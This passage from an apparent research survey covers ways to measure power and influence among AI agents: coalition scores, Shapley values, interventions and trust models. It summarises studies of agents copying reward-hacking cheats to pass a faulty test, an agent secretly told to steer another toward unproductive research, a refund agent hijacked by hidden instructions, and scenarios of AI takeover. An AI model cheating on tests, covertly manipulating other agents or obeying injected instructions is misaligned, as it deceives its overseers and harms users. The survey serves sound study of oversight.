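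Capacity doesn't measure the power to block. In the earlier vote with 50, 49 and 1 votes and a quota of 51, the minimal coalitions are X with Y and X with Z. All three agents have a capacity of 1/2, although only X can block every proposal. The Shapley–Shubik index is 2/3 for both X and A, the agent in the payment example, so it doesn't distinguish blocking from acting alone. Coleman's two measures distinguish them, because the power to initiate action is 1 for A and 0.6 for X, while the power to prevent action is 0.6 for A and 1 for X.

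Chen and colleagues also prefer capacity because permissions can change while a system runs. They list the minimal coalitions for each state that a configuration allows, then pool the lists. For example, if A can pay alone in one state but needs R's approval in another, the pooled list contains {A} and {A, R}. No single rule has both as minimal coalitions, so a pooled list may not provide the single rule needed to calculate the Shapley–Shubik index. Capacity can still be calculated from this list, and the scores are 1 for A and 1/2 for R.

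These measures use the smallest coalition, rather than an average, so that gaining an option never lowers an agent's score. Suppose an agent that can act with one partner also becomes able to act with two other agents together. Averaging would lower its score from 1/2 to 5/12, although it can still do everything it could before. The drawback is that some useful options don't raise the score. An agent that needs one particular reviewer scores 1/2, and so does an agent that can choose between two reviewers. The Shapley–Shubik index gives the first agent 1/2 and the second 2/3.

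An HHI of capacity scores doesn't show how many agents have to act together, just as an HHI of votes doesn't. The HHI is 0.1 both when ten agents can each make a payment alone and when all ten have to agree, but an attacker needs to compromise only one agent in the first case and all ten in the second. If a Codex assistant in Full Access mode starts nine copies of itself, the HHI falls from 1 to 0.1, while the number of participants needed stays at one. Reports that give an HHI of capacity scores should therefore also give the average number of participants required.

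### Fewer humans in the deciding groups

In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) of the policy institute RAND apply the same idea to whole societies, using social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups make decisions. They call a coalition decisive if it can settle a choice, and they propose tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them. In their model, people lose influence when they drop out of these coalitions, when AIs join them, or when AIs control which options reach the people who decide.

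A hypothetical committee shows why membership matters. Its five members decide by majority, so there are always ten minimal coalitions of three members each, even as AIs replace the human members one at a time.

| AI members | Minimal coalitions with only humans | Minimal coalitions with only AIs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 5 | 0 | 10 |

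The number and size of the coalitions never change, and the HHI of the votes stays at 0.2. But the first AI member removes six of the ten all-human coalitions, and the third lets the AIs decide without any human. Moon and Boudreaux recommend tracking membership over time because no single replacement looks catastrophic. They also suggest that policymakers consider a minimum human presence in decisive coalitions in areas such as military applications and critical infrastructure.

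In the model's end state, a single minimal coalition is decisive for all choices. Boudreaux's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (RAND, 2026) gives three reasons why people might be unable to reverse this. The AIs in control would have to decide to give power back, people might no longer have the skills to take over, and removing AIs from so many institutions would be costly and complex. The first reason follows from the model if "all choices" includes changes to the decision rules. The other two are predictions about people and institutions that the mathematics can't establish.

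An end state with a single minimal coalition is alarming only if that coalition is small or contains few humans. A committee of humans that decides everything unanimously also has just one minimal coalition, consisting of all its members, but people are still in control.

Codex shows why coalition membership needs its own measure. In Ask mode, 279 of the 597 achievable outcomes (47%) need a human, while in Auto mode none do, yet system authority and authority separation are the same in both modes. RAND is developing "agency audits" to assess how new AI models affect human decision-making, and the share of outcomes that need a human would be easy to include in them.

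### Possible is not the same as likely

Measures based on minimal coalitions don't capture how likely participants are to use the power they have. An assistant in Full Access mode scores 1 because it can delete important files alone, regardless of how often it would. Like the voting indices, these scores also leave out some kinds of influence, such as the influence of D's summaries in the software team.

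These measures give a required reviewer full credit even if it approves everything. Users of Claude Code accept 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the figure doesn't prove that users are careless. Better evidence comes from an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, in which Anthropic replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

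Anthropic was arguing for its own classifier, and people may be more careful with their own projects than the testers were in a test environment. But the gap between the testers and the classifier is very large, and AuthorityLens would give a tester and the classifier the same 1/2 score for any outcome that needed their approval. The same person may also be a real check at one stage and not at another, since Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they are shown but only 3% of individual permission requests. An analyst who knows how often a reviewer stops dangerous actions should report that rate next to the reviewer's score.

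Even people who make the final decision may add little independent judgement. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 specialists analyse data with an AI agent and recommend a policy. For each of several analytical decisions, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour. The specialists chose the agent's option on 86% of these decisions, against 50% expected by chance. Each specialist was needed to make a recommendation, even though the coin flips settled most of the analysis behind it.

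The AuthorityLens scores also depend on which outcomes are listed and on weighting them equally. Full Access adds two outcomes, changing a password and activating a group membership, which together raise system authority by 0.3 percentage points. If a bank gave the password change 10% of the total weight, the increase would be about 10 points. Chen and colleagues chose equal weights as a convention and allow other weights.

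An overlooked route can also make another outcome achievable or reduce the number of participants an outcome needs, so the measured system authority is a lower bound and the measured number of participants for each outcome is an upper bound. An individual participant's score can be too high or too low. If the Codex assistant could in fact achieve 100 of the 279 reviewed outcomes alone, its score in Ask mode would be 0.847 instead of 0.764, and the user's would be 0.149 instead of 0.233. Updates can open or close routes, so scores for the versions that Chen and colleagues obtained in August 2026 may not hold for later versions.

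## Measuring influence by changing what an agent does

Agent D in the software team has no vote and no key, so it scores 0 on every measure based on voting rules or permissions. Its influence appeared only when an experimenter reversed what it wrote and reran the decisions. This is an *intervention*, which means setting what an agent does or says from outside and observing what changes as a result.

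The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose an agent and a step, such as D's summary of the test results for one release.
2. Choose a replacement for what the agent did at that step.
3. Rerun everything after that step, many times with the original action and many times with the replacement.
4. Compare how often each outcome occurs in the two sets of runs.

For a yes–no outcome, the comparison gives

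average effect = P(outcome | do(original action)) − P(outcome | do(replacement))

The "do" means the experimenter set the action instead of letting the agent choose it. This avoids the problem with Gelman's measure, which gives a high score to a powerless agent that always happens to vote with a powerful bloc. Forcing that agent to vote the other way doesn't change the bloc's votes, so the agent's average effect is 0.

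The third step has to include every later decision. If the experimenter changed D's summary but kept the votes from the original run, D would seem to have no effect. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) makes the same point about agents playing repeated games, where an altered move changes the history that all later moves depend on.

### The choice of replacement

An experimenter can remove an agent's action, replace it with a neutral message, have the agent respond again, or replace the action with its opposite. Suppose D writes a summary recommending a release. The release passes in 90% of reruns that keep this summary and in 20% of reruns that replace it with one opposing the release. If D writes a new summary in each rerun, it recommends the release 80% of the time and opposes it 20% of the time, so the release passes in 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 20% = 76% of reruns.

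| Replacement for D's summary | Release passes | Average effect | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 70% | 0.20 | What if D had crashed? |
| A neutral message | 65% | 0.25 | How much did the content matter? |
| A fresh summary by D | 76% | 0.14 | How much did this summary matter, compared with what D usually writes? |
| The opposite recommendation | 20% | 0.70 | How far could someone who controlled D move the decision? |

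The measured effect of the same summary ranges from 0.14 to 0.70 depending on what replaces it, so a score means little unless the replacement is known. Researchers worried about dependence can remove the summary, while those worried about capture can replace it with its opposite. *Project Ariadne* (2026) applies the second method to single agents, replacing one step of an agent's reasoning with a contradictory one and regenerating everything after it.

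Measuring with fresh replies gives predictable agents low scores. If D recommended every release, a new summary would contain the same recommendation and the measured effect would be 0, although anyone who took over D could still change the decision.

Effects can also cancel out. If D's summaries raise the chance of passing by 0.7 for half of the releases and lower it by 0.7 for the other half, the average effect is 0. An influence score should therefore take the absolute value of the effect on each decision before averaging.

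### How many reruns

Agents choose their words partly at random, so two reruns can end differently even if the experimenter changes nothing. If the outcome occurs with probability *p* in one set of *N* runs and *q* in the other, the standard error of the average effect is

√((*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*)) ÷ *N*)

For removing D's summary, *p* is 0.9 and *q* is 0.7. With 10 runs of each kind, the 95% interval around the effect of 0.20 would be about −0.14 to 0.54. With 100 runs of each kind it would be 0.09 to 0.31, and with 1,000 it would be 0.17 to 0.23.

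This error also distorts the HHI. Suppose one of 100 agents has an effect of 0.5 and the others have none, and the outcome otherwise occurs half the time. With 100 runs of each kind, the estimate for an agent without influence will typically be off by about 0.06 in either direction. Taking absolute values turns all these errors into positive scores, which add up to about 5.6. The influential agent's share then falls from 1 to about 0.08, and the effective number of agents rises from 1 to about 50. An analyst can set every score whose interval includes 0 to zero, but this also removes agents with small real effects, so it is better to do more runs.

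### Influence on another agent's next action

An intervention can also measure what one agent does to another, without waiting for a final outcome. Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a score of this kind as a training reward. They compared how likely agent *j* was to take each action after what agent *k* actually did with how likely *j* was to take it on average over everything *k* might have done:

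influence of *k* on *j* = sum over *j*'s actions *a* of *p*(*a* | *k*'s action) × log₂(*p*(*a* | *k*'s action) ÷ *p*(*a*))

Here *p*(*a*) is that average, with each of *k*'s possible actions weighted by how likely *k* was to choose it. The formula is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Adding up *k*'s influence on all the other agents gives *k* a single score.

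Suppose *k* tells *j* to go or to wait, with equal probability, and *j* goes 90% of the time after "go" and 10% of the time after "wait". On average *j* goes half the time, so the influence of either message is 0.9 × log₂(0.9 ÷ 0.5) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1 ÷ 0.5) = 0.53 bits.

If *k* instead said "go" 95% of the time, *j* would go 86% of the time on average. A "go" would then have an influence of 0.01 bits and a "wait" 2.1 bits, for an average of 0.12. The average effect of "go" compared with "wait" is 0.8 in both cases, because *j* responds in the same way. Like a comparison with fresh replies, the divergence gives a predictable agent a low score. Averaged over many situations, it equals the mutual information between the two agents' actions, which measures how much knowing one action helps predict the other.

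In one game that Jaques and colleagues used, agents had to clean a river so that apples would grow. An agent rewarded for influence learned to move only when it was going after an apple. From its movements, another agent could tell that there was an apple outside its own field of view. This made the first agent influential, although it gave no orders and sent no messages.

Applying the score to language models takes extra work. Jaques and colleagues could calculate the probability of each action in a simple game, or train each agent to predict the others' actions. A language model can reply in so many ways that an experimenter has to sort the replies into a few categories, such as agreeing and refusing, and estimate the probabilities from repeated runs. The score also covers only the next action, and an agent could change how every other agent phrases its messages without changing any of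 their decisions.

A related measure isolates the part of an agent's effect on the outcome that passes through particular other agents. All of D's effect passes through A, B and C, because D can't publish or block anything itself. *Agent-Specific Effects* (2023) defines this measure and shows that data generally can't determine it without further assumptions about how chance affects each agent's choices.

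### When either agent suffices and when both are needed

Changing one agent at a time gives misleading scores when agents back each other up or depend on each other. Suppose agents A and B both object to a faulty release, and the release is blocked. One system might block a release after either objection, while another might require both.

| | Either suffices | Both needed |
|---|---|---|
| Release blocked if neither objects | no | no |
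| Release blocked if only one objects | yes | no |
| Release blocked if both object | yes | yes |
| Effect of removing A's objection | 0 | 1 |
| Effect of removing B's objection | 0 | 1 |
| Sum of the two effects | 0 | 2 |
| Each agent's Shapley value | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The first case is *overdetermination*, where any one of several agents is enough to produce the outcome, so removing just one changes nothing. Both agents score 0 although their objections blocked the release, and the influence shares are undefined. In the second case, each agent gets full credit for the same outcome, so the effects add up to 2.

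The Shapley value avoids both problems by averaging an agent's effect over every possible set of other agents. Let *v*(*S*) be the probability of the outcome when the agents in set *S* act as they did and the experimenter replaces the actions of all the others. For *n* agents, the Shapley value of agent *i* is

sum of *s*! × (*n* − *s* − 1)! ÷ *n*! × (*v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*))

over all sets *S* that leave out *i*, where *s* is the size of *S*. The weights are the same as in the Shapley–Shubik index, but a change in probability takes the place of a switch from losing to winning. When either objection suffices, A's effect is 1 if B has not objected and 0 if B has, for an average of 1/2. When both are needed, the effects are 0 and 1, with the same average. The values always add up to *v*(everyone) − *v*(nobody), which is 1 in both cases.

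However, the Shapley value, like the Shapley–Shubik index, doesn't show whether one agent is enough or both are needed. Reporting the single-removal effects next to the Shapley values distinguishes these two cases.

In *Causal Agent Replay*, Shah (2026) checked both methods on an artificial three-step run that fails only if two particular steps both go wrong. When redrawn, each of those steps goes wrong 30% of the time. The run therefore fails every time if both original steps are kept, 30% of the time if one is kept, and 9% of the time if neither is. The exact Shapley value of each of these two steps is half of (0.30 − 0.09) plus half of (1 − 0.30), or 0.455. Shah's estimates from repeated reruns were 0.44 and 0.45 for the two steps and about 0 for the third. The effects of redrawing one step at a time added up to more than the true total of 0.91.

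Copies of one model are especially likely to overdetermine an outcome, so an analyst should change all of them together, for the same reason it makes sense to merge them before calculating voting power. The same approach works for any group of agents if the analyst suspects that some would produce the same outcome when others are changed.

### The cost of testing every group

Calculating an exact Shapley value requires testing every set of agents, so 20 agents with 100 reruns of each set would take over 100 million runs. Removing agents only one or two at a time requires testing just 210 sets, but it misses cases where any one of three agents is enough to produce the outcome.

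Sampling is usually the better option. The experimenter starts with every agent's action replaced, restores the original actions one agent at a time in random order, and records how the outcome changes after each one. Each agent's average change over many random orders estimates its Shapley value. With 20 agents, one order takes 21 runs, so 200 orders take 4,200 runs. For a yes–no outcome, 200 orders give a standard error of at most 0.07 for each agent's value, regardless of the number of agents. That is precise enough to find a dominant agent, but not to rank agents whose values are all around 0.05.

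*MACIE* (Weinberg, 2025) uses random sampling for teams of reinforcement-learning agents. Shah's version follows each random order with its reverse, which tends to reduce the error. It also reruns a set each time it comes up, because reusing the first result would make the estimates look more certain than they are.

### Experiments on an agent's influence

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents to find out how cheating spreads between agents. The agents worked on programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code failed it. An agent could report the faulty test, or it could break its instructions and cheat by writing code that produced the wrong answer. In most experiments, Vaid planted a teammate's cheat in a record the other agents could read, then measured how many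 of them cheated.

One planted cheat, labelled as accepted, had a large effect on several OpenAI models.

| Model | No cheat in the record | One accepted cheat | Three accepted cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

The results for gpt-5.6-luna are nearly a textbook case of overdetermination. Three cheats in the record together raise the rate of cheating by 56 points, but removing one of them lowers it by at most about 4 points, assuming that the rate with two cheats is between 96% and 100%. If the three cheats are interchangeable, each has a Shapley value of about 0.19.

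The size of the effect also depends on the comparison. In a separate experiment, 7% of gpt-5.6-luna agents cheated when they worked alone, compared with 44% of team agents whose record contained no cheat. Much of this gap probably comes from one sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests counts as accepted. When single agents saw this sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that saw an empty record but not this sentence.

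These experiments measure the influence of only one of an agent's actions in one setting. When Vaid added a line stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance of the cheater's code, copying fell from 96% to 68%, so some of the influence came from the automatic check that labelled the code. The influence also depended on which model saw the code. When shown an accepted cheat, Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

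Vaid also planted one cheater in each of 12 networks of 256 agents, where every agent saw the work of six neighbours. On the first problem, cheating rose from 11% in the first round after the cheat to 30% three rounds later. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for other agents. But apart from the first cheater's neighbours, Vaid did not choose at random which agents had a cheating neighbour. Every network also had a planted cheater, so none could serve as a comparison. Some of the cheating may have had other causes, since in another experiment 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the test. The evidence about warnings is stronger because Vaid varied them between networks. When 64 planted honest agents warned their neighbours about the faulty test, cheating reached 12% instead of 30%.

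Persuasion is a more deliberate form of influence. In *Inter-Agent Influence*, Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026) compared runs with and without an instruction telling one agent to influence another. In one setting, two research agents shared a forum, and the first had a hidden instruction to steer the second towards an unproductive line of research. On average, the instruction raised by 21 percentage points the share of runs in which the second agent substantially changed direction. The increase was over 62 points when both agents were Claude Sonnet 4.6, but small or undetectable when the first agent was one of several other models.

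In a second setting, two agents negotiated a meeting time. An agent told to persuade got its preferred time in 36% of runs, up from 3%, but 35% of its negotiations ended without a meeting. Its average score, which counted no meeting as 0, hardly changed. The measured effect of persuasion therefore depended on whether the experimenter looked at how often the agent got its preferred time or at its average score.

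These experiments measure how much an agent can steer another when told to. Giving an agent that instruction is closer to replacing its action with the opposite than to removing the action. The experiments don't show how much the agent influences others in ordinary work. Smith and colleagues also estimated the effect separately for runs in which the agent tried to persuade. That comparison is less reliable because the experimenters assigned the instruction but didn't control whether the agents followed it.

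### Experiments on a model's influence

In a group of several models, one may prevail more often than the others. *Who Is the Influencer?* (Minegishi, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a naming game, in which agents come to agree on a name without central direction. Each population had 24 agents, eight from each of three models in the same family. Each agent's memory held the last 20 labels it had heard. At the start, it contained only the label assigned to that agent's model, a meaningless string such as "fmhja". At each step, a random agent said one of the three labels, and another random agent added it to its memory. Minegishi and colleagues rotated the labels among the models so that a model couldn't win just because its label was easier to adopt.

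The experiment consisted of 108 trials in each of seven model families. In every family, the population most often settled on the strongest model's label, followed by the middle model's and then the weakest's. In Google's Gemma 4 family, the largest model's label won 78% of the trials, compared with 33% expected by chance. In a control with three models of about the same size from different families, the labels won 39%, 36% and 25% of the trials, too close to show a clear leader.

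Minegishi and colleagues attribute the result to how strongly each model favours the label that is most common in its memory. If a label fills a share *m* of the memory, an agent says it with probability

*m* × (1 + *w* × (*m* − HHI of the labels in memory))

where *w* is the model's "assertion strength". With *w* = 0, an agent repeats labels in proportion to how often it has heard them. The largest Gemma model has a *w* of 3.44. If its memory contains two labels in a 60–40 split, the HHI is 0.52 and the model says the more common label 77% of the time. Its speech therefore stays consistent while other agents are still wavering.

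The three Gemma models differ much less in assertion strength than in how often they win. Their strengths are 3.44, 3.19 and 2.52, which as shares give an effective number of 2.95 models out of three. Using their shares of trials won instead gives an effective number of about 1.6. A small advantage decides most trials because agents keep amplifying whichever label is ahead, so outcomes can be much more concentrated than assertion strength.

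These experiments measure the influence of a model, not of an individual agent. Eight agents started with each label, and the results don't show what would have happened if one of them had behaved differently. The results also depend on the setup. In a smaller set of trials with Gemma models, the largest model won 42% of the time when agents remembered six labels and 83% when they remembered 20. The assertion strengths come from the trials they are meant to explain, so their agreement with the results is not an independent test. No label was correct, so the experiments don't show whether the strongest model would beat weaker models that had better evidence.

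### Experiments on a position's influence

An agent may be influential because of where it is in a network. Researchers have tested this with *committed minorities*, which are agents that always say the same name, whatever they hear. The population starts out all agreeing on a different name, and the experimenter looks for the *critical mass*, the smallest committed group that can overturn that agreement. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024), most of the populations had only 24 agents, and the critical mass ranged from 2% to 67% of the population depending on the model. In *Indirect tipping* (2026), the critical mass approached a fixed value as the population grew.

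In these early tests every agent could meet every other, so all positions were equal. Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, instead placed 10,000 simulated agents on networks in which some had far more connections than others. Running a language model for every exchange would have taken too much computing, so the agents followed response probabilities that earlier work had extracted from four models. The researchers ran the game 200 times for each size of committed group and defined the critical mass as the size at which the population switched in half the runs.

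On the most unequal network, the median critical mass was 3% when the committed agents had the most connections, 16% when they were in random positions, and 35% when they had the fewest connections. The committed agents behaved identically in all three cases, so the differences measure the influence of their positions.

The number of connections seems to explain nearly all of the difference. The best-connected 2.5% of agents had an average of 55 connections each, compared with 8.6 for the whole population, so they accounted for about 16% of all connections (counting each connection once for each agent it joins). A random 16% of agents would also account for about 16%, and the 35% with the fewest connections account for between 16% and 18%. These shares match only roughly because the critical masses are medians over many models and pairs of words, but they suggest that in this game an agent's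 number of connections is a fair measure of its position's influence.

The critical mass also depends on which word the committed agents promote. In a population of Llama agents where any two could meet, the median critical mass was 24% for overturning the word that such a population tends to prefer, and 0.2% for overturning the other word in favor of the preferred one. Removing one committed agent at a time would also give misleading scores, because a group well above the critical mass would still win after losing any single member.

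In a debate, position can mean speaking order. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Key Decision-Makers in Multi-Agent Debates*, had ten agents answer a question, read each other's answers in a set order, and answer again. Putting the agents with correct answers last raised accuracy on a logic test from 41% to 64% for a small Qwen model, and from 87% to 90% for GPT-4o-mini. Across nine models, the improvements were generally smaller on a set of math problems.

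In a further test on a few selected questions, the researchers started with 40 agents on one side and then added agents with the opposite answer, who spoke after them. Adding 20 was enough to change the result by 50%, although they made up only a third of the group. Later speakers had more influence whether or not they were right. Experiments that measure agents' influence in a debate should therefore reshuffle the speaking order between runs. Otherwise, an agent that always speaks last will get credit for influence that comes from its place in the order.

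### Replaying recorded runs

All these experiments began new runs, but an analyst often wants to know which step caused something that has already happened. Shah's Causal Agent Replay, a tool for finding that step, restores the instructions and message history an agent had at a chosen step, changes something, and lets the run continue. The user can have the agent choose again, force a particular action, change a tool's result, edit the history, or switch to a different model from that step on. Switching models helps separate the model's influence from the influence of its position, since the new model takes over the same role.

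Shah's main example is a customer-service agent that pays an improper refund after reading a message with hidden instructions. The agent decides to pay the refund in one step and issues it in the next, so the final step looks like the cause even though it only carries out the decision. Redrawing the final step would almost always lead to the same refund, while redrawing the decision often prevents it.

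Replay can also credit steps that had no effect. Suppose agent A makes an irrelevant remark, and agent B then approves a payment, which it does half the time whatever A says. Redrawing A's remark means rerunning B as well, so the payment goes through in half of the reruns. Compared with the original run, A seems to have an effect of 0.5. Shah's solution is to find the last step where redrawing still makes a detectable difference, which here is B's decision. This locates the point after which the outcome was settled, but it doesn't give every agent a score. To score A, an analyst should compare reruns that redraw its remark with reruns that keep the remark and redraw only what follows. The payment goes through half the time in both, so A's effect is 0.

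A replay may not reproduce the original run even when the analyst changes nothing. Commercial services can return different answers to the same request, partly because they process many requests together. Causal Agent Replay therefore reports how often the replayed actions match the originals. Shah found that a model running alone on a local computer with a fixed random seed repeated its actions exactly.

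The outside world is harder to restore. Shah's demonstrations use simulated tools, and the method doesn't cover real tools with side effects, such as payments. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (Liu and Li, 2026) notes that a text log isn't enough to reconstruct hidden state, undo irreversible operations or return an outside service to how it was. The paper describes a method for groups of agents, called C3, which also needs a restorable environment. C3 keeps the history up to one agent's decision, samples other messages the agent might have sent, and compares what follows.

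A full replay of the July attack would require copies of Hugging Face's systems, the message board and about 1,200 agents' virtual machines as they were at the time. A smaller test needs only the model and one agent's saved context. An investigator could have the agent choose its next action 100 times with PHASEONE's assignment in the context and 100 times with it deleted, to see whether the agent would have taken up the same work anyway. This would measure PHASEONE's immediate effect on that agent, but not what the other agents would have done in response.

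## Estimating influence from interaction records

An analyst who can't rerun the agents may have only a log of who wrote what, when, and perhaps who read it. Any influence score then depends on patterns in the log and on assumptions about what produced them. The simplest methods require few assumptions about how agents affect each other, but they also provide less information about influence.

### Activity, citations and centrality

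An activity share is an agent's fraction of the messages, assignments or other items in a log, such as PHASEONE's 10% of assignments. A citation share measures how often other agents refer to an agent's work or build on it, so it excludes messages that nobody used. Network centrality also gives more weight to references from work that others used in turn.

An example from Venkatesh and Cui, who studied groups of 8 to 512 agents, shows the difference. Their logs record "claims", which are pieces of reasoning, and the earlier claims each one builds on. In the example, one claim proposes a line of reasoning, a second revises it and a third contradicts it. A fourth revises the second, and a fifth merges the second, third and fourth into a final answer. Suppose a different agent made each claim. The last column below uses Katz centrality, in which each reference to a claim adds half a point plus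 half the score of the claim it comes from.

| Agent's claim | Share of claims | Share of references | Share of Katz centrality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.45 |
| Revision of the proposal | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| Objection to the proposal | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| Second revision | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| Final answer | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| HHI | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.33 |

The agent that wrote the final answer scores 0 in the last two columns, although it decided what went into the result. Being contradicted also counts toward the proposal's score in both columns. The one-half in the Katz formula is arbitrary, and changing it to one-tenth lowers the proposal's share from 0.45 to 0.36.

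### Whether effort is influence

Venkatesh and Cui report that "intellectual elites" emerge as groups grow. The concentration figures behind this finding, including the rise in the Gini coefficient from 0.20 to 0.39, describe reasoning effort. Venkatesh and Cui measure that effort by counting the claims each agent produced, so the figures show how concentrated activity is.

The paper gives no formula for its effective number of agents, but the figures fit 1 divided by the HHI. In a group of eight with roughly bell-shaped scores, an effective number equal to 88% of the group corresponds to a Gini of about 0.20 if calculated from the HHI and about 0.27 if calculated from the entropy. The paper reports 0.20. In the groups of 512, the effective number of about 330 agents means an HHI of 0.003, a very low concentration.

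Chance could explain much of even this small amount of concentration. If 512 equally active agents made an average of 1.8 claims each at random, the effective number of agents would be 64% of the group, the Gini would be about 0.41, and 83% of the agents would make at least one claim. Venkatesh and Cui report 64%, 0.39 and "above 80%". The largest groups also had about nine agents per subtask, compared with about two in the smallest, so each agent probably had fewer chances to contribute. Some of the concentration may still be real, since the top 10% of agents did 29% of the work, compared with about 25% expected by chance.

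The proposed cause of the elites is that claims that attract early attention then attract more. This effect seems weak. In the runs with GPT-4o-mini, a claim with ten times as much earlier activity was only about 1.4 times as likely to be picked up again, and some of that increase may be because better claims attract more attention at every stage.

Effort is also a poor guide to influence because much of it goes into runs that fail. Among the runs with the most intense activity, 68% failed, and the failed ones had more contradictions and fewer merged claims. An agent can add dozens of objections to such a run without changing its outcome.

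### The DeGroot model

The DeGroot model makes a specific assumption about how influence works. Each agent holds a numerical estimate, such as the probability that a release is safe, and in every round replaces it with a weighted average of all the agents' estimates. The weights form a trust matrix *T*, where *T*ᵢⱼ is the weight that agent *i* gives to agent *j* and each row adds up to 1. If *p*(*t*) is the list of estimates after *t* rounds, then

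*p*(*t*) = *T* × *p*(*t* − 1)

Suppose a hub gives a weight of 0.8 to itself and 0.1 to each of two helpers, and each helper gives 0.5 to the hub and 0.5 to itself.

| Trust placed by | In the hub | In helper 1 | In helper 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hub | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Helper 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Helper 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

If the hub starts with an estimate of 1 and the helpers with 0, the hub's estimate moves to 0.8, then 0.74, then 0.722, while the helpers' estimates move to 0.5, then 0.65, then 0.695. All the estimates approach 0.714. The hub's long-run influence is therefore 71.4%, the weight of its starting estimate in the final consensus.

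The influence shares can also be found without simulating any rounds. They are the numbers *s*₁ to *s*ₙ that add up to 1 and satisfy

*s*ⱼ = *s*₁*T*₁ⱼ + *s*₂*T*₂ⱼ + … + *s*ₙ*T*ₙⱼ

In matrix terms, *s* is the left eigenvector of *T* with eigenvalue 1. The hub's share satisfies *s* = 0.8*s* + 0.5(1 − *s*), so *s* = 0.5 ÷ 0.7 = 0.714. The helpers split the rest equally, with 0.143 each. The HHI is 0.55 and the effective number of agents is 1.8.

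Under the equation, an agent is influential when other influential agents trust it. Golub and Jackson (2010) point out in *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds* that sociologists' measures of prestige and Google's ranking of web pages use the same idea.

The hub receives only 60% of the trust in the matrix (1.8 out of 3), but it has 71% of the influence because it mostly trusts itself. This is a problem when estimating influence from logs, which may show whom an agent reads but not how much weight it gives its own view. If the hub gave itself a weight of 0.5 and split the rest between the helpers, its influence would be 0.5. With a self-weight of 0.95, its influence would be 0.91. The HHI would rise from 0.38 in the first case to 0.83 in the second, with no change in who reads whom.

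An analyst who has the agents' estimates from many rounds can instead infer the weights, including self-trust, by regressing each agent's new estimate on everyone's previous ones. But a group of 100 agents has 9,900 weights to estimate, and these may change between topics. Language models also respond to arguments, so one good message may move an agent much further than the sender's usual weight suggests.

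### When a crowd is wise

Golub and Jackson used the DeGroot model to show that a group's consensus converges to the truth as the group grows if and only if the largest influence share shrinks to zero. They assumed that the agents' starting estimates are independent and correct on average.

The reason is closely related to the HHI. The consensus is the sum of the starting estimates, each multiplied by its agent's influence share. If every starting estimate has variance σ², then

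variance of the consensus = σ² × (*s*₁² + … + *s*ₙ²) = σ² × HHI

In this model, the effective number of agents is exactly the number of independent estimates whose plain average would be equally accurate. The HHI always lies between the square of the largest share and the largest share itself, so one approaches zero exactly when the other does.

A large group can easily fail this condition. If every agent, including the leader, gives the leader at least 10% of its trust, the leader's influence is at least 10%, however many rows *T* has. *(Failure of the) Wisdom of the crowds in an endogenous opinion dynamics* (2013) describes a similar case, in which everyone who joins gives a fixed fraction of their links to one agent. More generally, Golub and Jackson show that a group fails the condition if a small set of agents keeps a minimum share of everyone else's attention, whether directly or through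 intermediaries. They also found that how quickly a group reaches consensus doesn't indicate whether the consensus is right.

Concentration can still help when the agents differ in accuracy. *How social influence affects the wisdom of crowds in influence networks* (2022) shows that social influence improves a group's judgement if more accurate members have relatively more influence, and harms it if they have less. In the example, if all three agents are equally accurate, the hub's dominance raises the variance of the consensus from 0.33σ² to 0.55σ². If the hub's variance is a quarter of each helper's, its dominance lowers the variance of the consensus from 0.25σ² to 0.17σ².

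The independence assumption is harder to defend for AI agents. If the starting errors of any two agents have correlation ρ, the variance becomes σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ) × HHI), so it never falls below ρσ², however evenly the agents share influence. Copies of the same model are likely to make similar errors, so a group of them can have a very low HHI and still be confident in a wrong answer.

### Transfer entropy

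Transfer entropy doesn't assume that agents average their estimates. The physicist Thomas Schreiber introduced it in 2000 to measure how much one process's past helps to predict another's future:

transfer entropy from *k* to *j* = *H*(*j*'s next action, given *j*'s past) − *H*(*j*'s next action, given both pasts)

Here *H* is Shannon entropy in bits. Taking *j*'s own past into account prevents *k* from getting credit when *j* repeats itself. In the example where *k* tells *j* to go or wait with equal probability and *j* obeys 90% of the time, the transfer entropy is 0.53 bits if *j*'s past doesn't help predict its next action. Jaques and colleagues' formula gave the same figure using *j*'s known responses to *k*, whereas transfer entropy uses only which events tended to follow which others.

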